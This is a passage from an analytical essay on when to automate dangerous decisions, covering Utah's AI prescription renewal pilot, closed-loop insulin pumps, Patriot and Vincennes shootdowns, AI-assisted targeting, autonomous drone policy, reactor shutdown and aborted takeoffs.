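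Published accounts of the phases differ. Nonalgorithmic describes the first 250 requests in each group of medicines, which would mean many more reviews. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that reviewers will sample only 10 percent of cases in the second phase.

The largest change is between phases 1 and 2, when doctors stop approving renewals beforehand. A doctor who reviews a renewal the next day can still phone the patient, and one extra day on an unsuitable cholesterol drug will rarely hurt anybody. But an extra day on a blood thinner could seriously harm someone who has started bleeding. In phase 3, doctors would review at most 10 percent of the renewals that the program approves, so their reviews could help find recurring faults but would no longer protect each patient.

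The rarer dangerous renewals are, the less likely a sample is to include one. Suppose the service handles 10,000 renewals a month and one in 1,000 is dangerous. A 5 percent sample would include at least one dangerous renewal in only about 39 percent of months, and a 10 percent sample in about 63 percent. The reviewer would also have to recognise that the renewal was dangerous.

### What the doctors' agreement measures

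In May 2026 Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot, when doctors still reviewed everything. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases. The first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91 percent of them, and either the first or a second doctor agreed with 97 percent. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the doctors who did not agree wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The AI passed the other 28 percent of cases to a doctor, and doctors considered 31 percent of those referrals overly cautious.

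The AI's sorting was of some use, since its results were better than approving every request would have produced. Doctors apparently would have renewed about 74 of every 100 prescriptions on the information they had: 91 percent of the 72 that the AI recommended and 31 percent of the 28 that it referred. Approving every request would therefore have matched the doctors' decisions about 74 percent of the time.

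The 97 percent figure is less informative, because the second doctor looked only at disputed cases and so could only raise the rate of agreement. Of every 100 recommended renewals, the first doctor questioned nine, and the second also questioned about three of those nine. If second doctors question 9 percent of all renewals, as the first ones did, they would also have questioned about six of the other 91. Both doctors would then have approved only about 85 of the 100. Either figure could be useful, but 97 percent is the share that at least one doctor approved, and a cautious regulator would want the lower figure, the share that both would approve.

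The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. They have medical licences to protect, which is a reason to take their judgement seriously, but their employer benefits if the pilot succeeds. Automation bias may also have affected them, since they were reviewing decisions the AI had already made. The state has since started an independent review. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, also reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This suggests that the AI's decisions fall within the normal range of medical opinion.

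Independent reviewers would still miss some errors if they saw only what the AI had collected. According to the AI office's memorandum, pharmacy records show which drugs a patient has picked up, but not recent blood tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. If the woman on apixaban doesn't mention her weight loss, the AI and two doctors could all approve the wrong dose.

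To find out whether the renewals harmed anyone, researchers would have to follow the patients, count their bleeds, strokes, hospital admissions and missed doses, and compare the results with those of similar patients who renewed in the ordinary way. On its page for the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, posted about three months after the launch, the AI office says that neither the company nor the public had reported any serious safety incident. Reviewers rated the risk from disagreements between the AI and the doctors as minor to moderate at most. These findings are reassuring, but doctors were still stopping any bad renewals they noticed. The agreement also requires Doctronic to report only the harm it learns of, and a hospital treating a bleeding patient may not know that an AI renewed the prescription.

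The sample is also small. Nonalgorithmic cites data showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September. Even if none of 600 renewals caused serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as one in 200, at 95 percent confidence. A drug that kills one patient in 10,000 would almost certainly not have caused a death in so few renewals.

Refusing or delaying a renewal can also do harm. The memorandum cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Only some of those failures involve expired prescriptions, and the office admits it does not yet have robust evidence of the pilot's benefits. But a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets while waiting six weeks for an appointment is worse off than one who gets a sensible renewal in minutes. Adam Oskowitz,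 one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Approving more would reduce needless referrals, but would probably also let through more renewals that a doctor would have questioned.

### The medical board's objection

On April 20, 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They complained that they had heard about the agreement only after the service was running. They also argued that every refill requires a doctor to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary, and look for side effects and new interactions. Without this review, they wrote, patients could stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

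In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), Alan Smith, the board's chair, says that blood thinners can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer, and that he often finds a patient's condition has changed after six months. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) adds that doctors use expiring prescriptions to get patients in for other checks. An AI could renew every prescription correctly and still cause some of those patients to miss a diagnosis.

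The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce said that a licensed doctor was approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. The department invited the board to help examine the data and future proposals.

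The board's description of refills is a little idealised. As the AI office later noted, clinicians in ordinary practice often approve refills from a queue with limited review, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill without a doctor's permission. In its main reply, though, the state defends phase 1, while the board is worried about what happens once doctors stop approving renewals beforehand. The office concedes more in its own memorandum, where it accepts that an up-to-date medical history matters most in treating chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

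The dispute led to changes. In its May 6 memorandum, the office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and Perrone reported in July that it was off the list. For apixaban and similar drugs, the office wanted the program to ask about bleeding before each refill and send any patient with a warning sign to a doctor. The first refill would last only 30 days, and the patient would have to see a doctor at about day 90 for a kidney test and a review of whether she still needed the drug. Somebody might well notice at that visit that the 82-year-old had lost weight.

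The office also recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records or accept a free video appointment, but it did not want to require either. It estimated that about 10 to 25 percent of American adults have no regular primary care provider, and those patients may need the service most. It wanted the company to drop the claim in its terms of service that it could not be liable for malpractice.

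Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase 1, according to Fierce Healthcare, although Doctronic had expected to move to fully automatic renewals soon. The state and the board had set up a joint working group. The original agreement allowed one extension of up to a year, and Nonalgorithmic described the service as available on November 19, 2026. Utah has meanwhile added three pilots, one of which covers first prescriptions for acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). With a renewal, a clinician has already chosen the drug and the patient has taken it. A first prescription lacks both safeguards, so its safety depends more on which drugs the program may choose.

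### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, and the dose they need changes with food, exercise, illness and sleep. An automated system links a glucose sensor under the skin to an insulin pump. The sensor sends a reading every five minutes, and a program adjusts the dose without the user's approval. This is level 7 automation with a drug that can kill, and it is the strongest counterexample to the idea that a person should approve every dangerous decision.

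Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) tested one such system in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*. They assigned 112 patients to the automated system and 56 to a pump and sensor without automatic control. The share of time that patients' glucose stayed in the target range rose from 61 to 71 percent with the automated system and remained at 59 percent in the other group. The adjusted difference was about 2.6 hours a day. Patients with the automated system also spent slightly less time with low glucose, so the system did not achieve this improvement simply by giving more insulin and causing more overdoses.

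Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar. One patient with the automated system developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, after the equipment that carries insulin from the pump into the body failed. The trial was too small to rule out rare but serious harms. With 112 people over six months, the true rate of severe low blood sugar could have been as high as about five episodes per 100 patients per year.

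The program that Brown and colleagues tested forecasts glucose half an hour ahead. It reduces the background flow of insulin when it predicts a fall and stops the flow when it predicts a dangerous low. When it predicts a high, it can give an extra dose at most once an hour, and only 60 percent of the amount that the usual formula recommends. The patient still enters meals and can stop the pump. If readings stop arriving, the program soon returns to a background rate that the patient and doctor set in advance.

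These limits work because frequent readings show when a dose was wrong. If a dose is slightly too large, the next few readings begin to fall and the pump can hold back insulin. An alarm can also wake the patient, who can eat sugar. Human approval would add little here, since nobody can sensibly approve 288 adjustments a day and the patient is asleep for about a third of them.

All of this depends on the sensor being accurate. Suppose a patient's glucose is really 100 milligrams per decilitre but the sensor reads 200, and one unit of insulin lowers it by 50. To reach a target of 110, the usual formula gives 1.8 units. The 60 percent limit reduces this to about 1.1 units, which could still bring the patient's true glucose down to about 46, low enough to need treatment. The sensor might continue to show a safe level. Because the system relies on the same faulty sensor to detect the mistake,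 it could give a second dose an hour later.

Sensors sometimes read too high or too low. Paracetamol, a common painkiller, made some older sensors read too high, which could lead a pump to give too much insulin. Sleeping on a sensor can make it read too low. In November 2025 Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give falsely low readings over long periods. It had received reports of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide possibly linked to the fault. A pump that relies on a falsely low reading will withhold insulin, and the patient's blood sugar can climb for hours.

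Those reports don't show how many of the patients had automated pumps. Someone who injects insulin by hand can make the same mistake from the same reading, by skipping a dose or eating sugar they don't need. But they may notice feeling thirsty and unwell, and can check the reading with a finger-prick test. Patients using automated systems can do this too, but those who have had months of good readings may be slow to check, and those who are asleep can't.

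Some systems leave the patient even less to do. In *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (2022), Russell and colleagues tested a device that needs only the patient's body weight to start. At meals, patients enter only whether the meal is usual, larger or smaller. Over 13 weeks, the device lowered average blood sugar more than usual care did. Severe low blood sugar was more frequent with the device, at 17.7 episodes per 100 patients per year compared with 10.8 under usual care, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The trial therefore supports more automation for controlling average blood sugar, but leaves its effect on the most dangerous errors uncertain.

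An insulin pump delivers a potentially lethal drug with less supervision than the Utah pilot applies to cholesterol tablets, yet both arrangements are defensible. The pump makes small decisions and measures the result within minutes, whereas a 90-day renewal is one large decision whose effect might go unmeasured until the tablets run out. The Utah office's proposals for apixaban, which include a shorter first refill and a kidney test at about day 90, may therefore protect patients better than having a doctor approve the renewal from the same incomplete record.

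## Decisions to use lethal force

An automated insulin pump can make up for a slightly wrong dose within minutes, but nobody can undo a missile strike. Air defence crews can cause deaths by firing at the wrong target or by holding fire when an enemy missile is approaching, and they sometimes have about a minute to decide.

### From detection to firing

Most decisions to use force have five steps: detecting an object, identifying it, selecting it as a target, approving the attack and firing. Detection is information acquisition, identification is information analysis, selection and approval make up the decision stage, and firing is action implementation. A designer can automate most of this sequence and still leave a person in control of the weapon, as in the THAAD missile defence system described in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*. The value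 of that control depends on what the person can find out before launching, and how quickly.

Patriot, an American system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, has two modes that differ mainly in the approval step. Hawley (2017) describes both in *Patriot Wars*. He is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory whose work on Patriot goes back more than 35 years.

| Step | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
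|---|---|---|
| Detect | Radar finds and tracks the object | The same |
| Identify | The computer classifies it; the crew can add outside information | The same |
| Select | The computer helps; the crew apply the rules of engagement | The computer selects; the crew have few ways to influence it |
| Approve | The system holds fire unless an operator authorises it (level 5) | The system fires unless an operator stops it (level 6) |
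| Fire | The system launches; an operator can abort the missile in flight | The same |

A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the designers had adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and objects are easier to confuse, so the Army originally told crews not to use the automatic mode.

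In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an interception. According to Hawley, the Army came home overconfident in the automatic mode, then trained crews less and staffed them with less experienced people. He wrote a paper warning about this in 1992, but it had no effect.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

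Early in the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side and killed three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003. Official reports give the date as March 22 because it was not yet midnight in London.

According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the crew. They sent the electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, received no reply and fired. Their missile killed the pilot and the navigator instantly.

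The British inquiry found several contributory causes. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when they should have covered only those Iraq was likely to have, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery's crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace.

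The crew had about one minute to decide. Cummings, however, writes in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that operators in the Patriot shootdowns had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. Both figures could be right if the minute covers the whole engagement and the ten seconds only the veto period. But they suggest different levels of automation. The system was at level 5 if the crew had to launch the missile, as the ministry's account implies, and at level 6 if they could only veto the launch.

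Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the object had been a real anti-radiation missile, a crew that waited might have died.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. Hawley explains that they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On April 2, radar interference created a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at battalion level, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. With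 no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The standby rule was meant to trap errors, but the officer either did not know or forgot under pressure that returning a launcher to ready amounted to approval. A hospital would have the same problem if a nurse pressed a button thinking it only prepared a pump, when it also started the drug.

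The investigations reached different conclusions about blame. US Central Command attributed the Tornado's misidentification to its failed transponder. It found no negligence and concluded that the crew that fired had followed the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules but criticised the rules themselves. In the F/A-18 case, NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that investigators found violations of standard launch procedures. Hawley adds that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

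The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found problems beyond the crews. It reported that the main identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. It also judged the largely automatic protocol poorly suited to a war in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot had to engage nine enemy ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 sorties for each missile.

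When there are few real targets, a large share of even a very accurate system's engagements can be mistakes. The board estimated that Patriot units might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they made two million such observations and one in a million led to a launch, the batteries would fire at two friendly aircraft. They also engaged all nine enemy missiles, so two of their 11 engagements, or 18 percent, would be mistakes. The US Army Research Laboratory reported the same percentage for the actual war and called it unacceptable. Yet none of the nine missiles did any damage or killed anyone in the coalition forces, so a system less ready to fire could also have led to damage or deaths.

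The board wanted operators to have more control, although it accepted that heavy missile attacks would need the automatic design. More control helps only if operators have the skill to use it. In a briefing quoted in GovExec's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' skill in keeping track of aircraft. A general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley doubts that even well-trained people can reliably supervise such a system.

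After the second accident, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Getting permission would often have taken too long to stop a ballistic missile, but luckily Iraq fired no more of them.

### The USS Vincennes

Fifteen years earlier, a crew had shot down an airliner after misreading correct data. On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes fired two missiles at an Iranian Airbus over the Persian Gulf, according to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reports that all 290 people on board died.

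The ship's Aegis system, a network of radars and computers, tracked the airliner as it flew slowly and climbed in a civilian corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* recounts that the crew concluded it was flying at a fighter's speed and descending, possibly to attack. The captain ordered the launch when the aircraft was nine miles away. The ship's records showed a speed far below the crew's estimate of 450 knots, according to an ABC News account in the Los Angeles Times' *Report to Show Human Error in Downing of Airbus, ABC Says*.

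Crew members also reported a transponder code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, although the data tapes show the airliner continuously sending a different one. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, which compares the tapes with the crew's reports, adds that another American ship watching the same aircraft, the Sides, identified it as non-hostile seconds before the launch.

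The official inquiry attributed the disaster mainly to the operators, but Cummings puts more blame on the display, which did not show how fast the aircraft was climbing or descending. Crew members had to work this out themselves from altitudes at different moments, in the middle of a battle. Both explanations could be correct, since a bad display makes a frightened person more likely to make a mistake.

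The Vincennes case is good evidence that leaving the choice to people doesn't make it safe, but weaker evidence for letting the computer choose. A simple arrow showing that the airliner was climbing might have been enough to prevent the shootdown, and it would have automated only the analysis. An automatic firing rule that required the target to be descending would have spared the airliner but not the Tornado, which was descending when it met Patriot's criteria.

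### Whether an interface can be a moral buffer

Cummings also argues that an interface can become a "moral buffer", which allows people to distance themselves ethically from what they do. A screen makes the victims remote, and a recommendation can make the computer seem to be in charge. An operator who feels less responsible might check less carefully, or attack someone they would have spared at close range.

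Cummings's evidence for the effect of distance includes Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments, in which participants believed they were giving another person painful electric shocks. She reports that 70 percent refused when they could see the person, compared with 35 percent when the person was somewhere remote. She also cites the military psychologist Dave Grossman, who found that significant numbers of soldiers refused to kill in hand-to-hand combat but almost none refused to fire from a distance. Neither comparison involves automation, and a gun crew firing over a hill is equally remote from its victims whether it uses a paper map or a computer.

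The most relevant study for automation is a simulated flight experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 2000. Participants who had to justify their strategies and results followed wrong advice less often and missed fewer events that the computer had failed to report. Making people feel accountable can apparently reduce automation bias. Cummings also suggests that an interface itself may weaken responsibility and so make it easier for people to kill. The experiment doesn't establish this, and she acknowledges that researchers understand it poorly.

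The idea of a moral buffer also fits the shootdowns badly. The crews of the Vincennes and of the Patriot battery that hit the Tornado thought something was about to attack them, and fear seems to explain their haste better than detachment does. A moral buffer is more plausible for someone who approves targets from a safe office hundreds of miles away.

Cummings suggests involving as few people as possible in a decision, because people working in groups tend to put in less effort and feel less responsible. If she is right, some common safeguards, such as requiring a second approver, could backfire. The second approver might catch errors that the first one missed, but each might also rely on the other.

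### AI-supported target selection in Gaza

Patriot and Aegis classify objects already in the air. Newer systems search intelligence data and suggest people or buildings to attack, so automation now also helps select targets on the ground.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender'*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that about 10 percent of its identifications were wrong. Some said they had spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

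Both sides agree that the system existed but disagree about how officers used it. If the officers' account is accurate, the check could catch a woman marked by mistake but would have missed almost every man marked by mistake, even though a person formally approved every strike.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). At least 123 of the dead were children, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026).

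The US military opened an investigation in March (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Newsweek (November 2026) reported that the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Most of what the public knows about the causes therefore comes from officials who spoke to journalists about an unpublished review.

凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American reporting, gives the fullest account of the American errors that led to the strike on an Iranian primary school. American intelligence had recorded the site as military years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on Maven, Palantir's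 AI-supported targeting platform, and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information.

| Claim | Who makes it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| American missiles hit the school | The UN mission, and US officials speaking to journalists | Well supported, though as of September the US had not publicly accepted responsibility |
| The intelligence was years out of date | Officials involved in the Pentagon review | Several outlets report it, but the review is unpublished |
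| Maven recommended the site | Bloomberg | Reported but not officially confirmed |
| Staff relied too much on Maven | Officials involved in the Pentagon review | Palantir replies that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in them |
| A person made the final decision | David Petraeus, a retired general | His belief, not a finding of the inquiry |

The headline of Erfan's article makes a stronger claim than these reports do. The officials listed overreliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts, and their accounts do not show how much each contributed. Someone using the same outdated record without Maven might have approved the same strike.

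AI's greatest effect may have been to replace human work. Erfan writes that staff relied on it for work that used to take analysts hours. An analyst who spent some of that time studying a recent photograph would have had evidence independent of the database, much as the nurse in the insulin case did when she looked up the patient's earlier dose. Newsweek reported that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. That is not the time spent on each target, since teams can work in parallel and prepare targets in advance. But the pace suggests that they may have had little time to recheck a site that the database already listed as military.

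If Petraeus is right, the strike met the half of the 2007 rule on lethal decisions that covers the final choice. That was not enough to protect the school. The person approving the strike needed a reason to doubt the record, but the 2019 note that could have given one was in a system that the main database could not reach.

### Drones that attack without human selection

Some drones may already have killed people without anyone choosing the particular target. *AI Is Killing Autonomously* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a case from the war in Ukraine in which a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones attacked a field near Bakhmut in about 2024 and killed at least two combatants. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that AI had identified the targets, and that his side just launches such drones and knows that "everything will be dead" in the chosen area. A manufacturer has a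 commercial interest in such claims, so his account is weaker evidence than an independent investigation would be.

The second case has better support. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Forensic analysis found that it had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. The immediate cause was apparently a flying error, so the case provides little evidence about whether the drone could recognise a propane tank. A pilot with a working video link might have steered around the building or called off the attack.

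Radio links between drones and their operators are often unavailable in Ukraine because each side jams the other's signals. A drone that needs approval before it strikes cannot strike once jamming cuts it off, which gives armies a strong reason to let it continue alone. The operator can then control only what they set before launch, such as the area, the duration and the kind of target.

Activists say that armed forces have used drones capable of independent strikes in some instances, but not yet on a wide scale, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

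### The arguments over a ban

In *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It also wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons outright. The objection to unpredictability is partly legal. Attackers must take precautions to protect civilians, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that commanders cannot do so properly if they cannot foresee what a machine-learning system will attack.

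He also sees a gap in accountability. International criminal law usually requires intent connected to a specific attack. A commander who launches a drone that unforeseeably kills someone while out of contact, with no witnesses, is unlikely to face prosecution. Others reply that existing law is sufficient because commanders remain responsible for the weapons they deploy. This argument is persuasive when a commander ignores a known danger, but less so when nobody can reconstruct what the drone detected. A ban is one possible remedy. Another is for states to make themselves and the manufacturers liable for the harm, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz proposes.

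The case for automation is strongest in missile defence. If a crew had to approve every interception in a heavy attack, the delay would let some missiles through and people would die. This argument is much weaker for automatic attacks on people, who move far more slowly than missiles, so there is usually more time for a human to decide.

Supporters can also argue that machines would make fewer mistakes, since a computer doesn't panic as the crew of the Vincennes may have done. That may be true for some tasks, but the shootdowns are too few and too different from each other to yield comparable error rates. A fair test would give crews and computers the same tracks, including false radar returns and aircraft with damaged transponders, and count both the friendly aircraft they shot down and the missiles they let through. It would also include crews who receive the computer's recommendation,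 because wrong advice can make people less accurate, as it did in the simulated battle by Rovira and colleagues.

A ban limited to weapons that target people would leave Patriot in service, which makes it easier for governments to accept, but it would not cover much of the harm described here. Patriot's computer was targeting supposed missiles when it killed three airmen, the drone in Zaporizhzhia was targeting fuel tanks, and the missiles in Minab hit a building that a person had probably approved as a target. Preventing those deaths would have required better identification, current intelligence and limits on where the weapon could operate.

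### American policy and the Geneva conference

The Pentagon's main policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The version issued in January 2023 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if an operator can stop it. Patriot's automatic mode would fit that definition. The directive doesn't ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though some supervised defensive systems are exempt.

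"Appropriate" can be interpreted in many ways. Hawley reports that American air defence had worked under a similar requirement for "positive human control" for about 20 years, but nobody had clearly defined it. In practice, officials could treat it as satisfied with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. A stricter policy could specify how much time operators must have, what independent information they must see and what share of planted errors they must catch in tests.

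On October 22, 2026, 50 states, including Ireland, France, Germany and Brazil, called for formal negotiations for an international treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Guardian. They proposed 25 days of talks in 2027 to produce a draft. The United States largely prefers to let each state impose its own controls under existing humanitarian law. Russia and Israel also opposed a timetable for a binding agreement. Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failure to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed.

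The decision fell to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. The conference opened in Geneva on November 16 and ended early on November 21. Delegates agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that others might view it less favorably. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin by the end of 2026.

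Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed on the last night. An early proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol. By about two in the morning, the proposal was for "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force undecided. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty, but the Associated Press reported the same outcome.

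The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block any text it produces by 2028. Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to negotiate them elsewhere, which would let them agree on stricter limits but might leave out Russia and the United States.

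## When high automation is the safer choice

The case for moderate automation of dangerous decisions assumes that a person has time to respond and that the design needs a human fallback. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens allowed high automation when either assumption is false.

The argument against high autonomy rests in part on the premise that a person who keeps the final choice will stop some of the machine's errors. If the person has no time to judge, they will miss nearly all of them, and waiting for approval will still block correct actions. Suppose a system that pulls aircraft away from the ground triggers 100 times, 98 of them correctly, and pilots approve in time in only one case out of ten. Requiring approval would prevent at most two needless pull-ups, and about 88 aircraft would hit the ground.

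The other premise is that the design relies on a human fallback. If nobody ever has to take over, inattention does no harm, and a passenger can safely sleep in the back of a driverless taxi. But the machine then has to handle every failure, including its own, without human help.

The machine can still be wrong in either exception, so a designer who drops human approval has to show that its errors are rare or mild enough to accept.

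### Reactor shutdown

Many nuclear reactors shut down when circuit breakers cut the power that holds up the control rods. The rods then drop into the core and stop the chain reaction. For faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects safety systems to start automatically and need no human help, according to its *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024). Western European regulators have a similar rule for reactors, but count the 30 minutes from the start of the fault, while ONR counts from when operators learn of it.

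Operators need the 30 minutes for diagnosis, because a reactor can fail in many ways and the cause may not be obvious. Under international standards, designers should also assess whether an operator could make things worse by misreading the fault. Whether operators have enough time therefore depends on how hard the problem is as well as how many minutes they have, and ONR accepts that the 30-minute rule may have little value at simpler facilities.

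Operators can still start a safety system, but the design should prevent them from cancelling a correct safety action. Suppose, using invented figures, that the automatic system fails once in 10,000 emergencies and the operators fail once in ten. If their failures are independent, both fail only once in 100,000 emergencies. Needless shutdowns become more common, since either the operators or the machine can cause one. A needless shutdown interrupts the electricity supply and costs money, but it is far less dangerous than running through a serious fault. The fuel still produces heat after a shutdown, so the plant has to keep cooling it.

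Automatic shutdown failed twice at the Salem plant in New Jersey, on February 22 and 25, 1983. *Issue 75*, a summary by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that the shutdown signal was sent but neither of the two breakers opened, because poor maintenance had left parts badly worn. The operators shut the reactor down by hand both times. The NRC warned that if the reactor had been at full power, pressure in the reactor system would have risen considerably without prompt action.

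Having two breakers gave little protection because both had received the same poor maintenance. The NRC then required plants to test their breakers after maintenance, and required plants with Salem's type of reactor to connect the automatic shutdown signal to a second device for opening the breakers. Salem is a good argument for letting people start a shutdown themselves, but not for making the machine wait for their approval.

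### Aborting a takeoff

Before each takeoff, an airliner's crew calculates V1, the highest speed at which they can still decide to stop and stay on the runway. SKYbrary's *Rejected Takeoff* explains that beyond V1 they must continue, because the aircraft should be able to climb away even after losing one engine. If the aircraft turns out to be unable to fly, the crew has to stop anyway and will probably run off the end of the runway. At 140 knots an aircraft covers about 72 metres a second, so two seconds of hesitation use up 144 metres of runway.

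Crews often make the wrong decision about whether to abort a takeoff at high speed. OPSGROUP, an organisation for pilots and aircraft operators, cites a study in which almost half of these aborts were mistakes. The Dutch aerospace research centre NLR (2010) found that crews had trouble recognising when an aircraft was unsafe to fly and still took a long time to detect a problem, decide and act.

NLR also found that 82 percent of the aborts had nothing to do with the engines, so a computer that monitored only the engines would react faster than a crew but miss most of the events that lead crews to stop. The other problems are harder to sort into those that justify stopping and those that don't. In 2008 a Learjet's tyres burst as it took off from Columbia, South Carolina. The crew aborted after V1, and the overrun killed four of the six people on board. In 2017 the crew of an MD-83 in Michigan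 also aborted after V1, because a jammed control surface on the tail kept the nose from rising. Everyone survived the overrun. A computer that always continued after V1 would probably have saved the Learjet but destroyed the MD-83.

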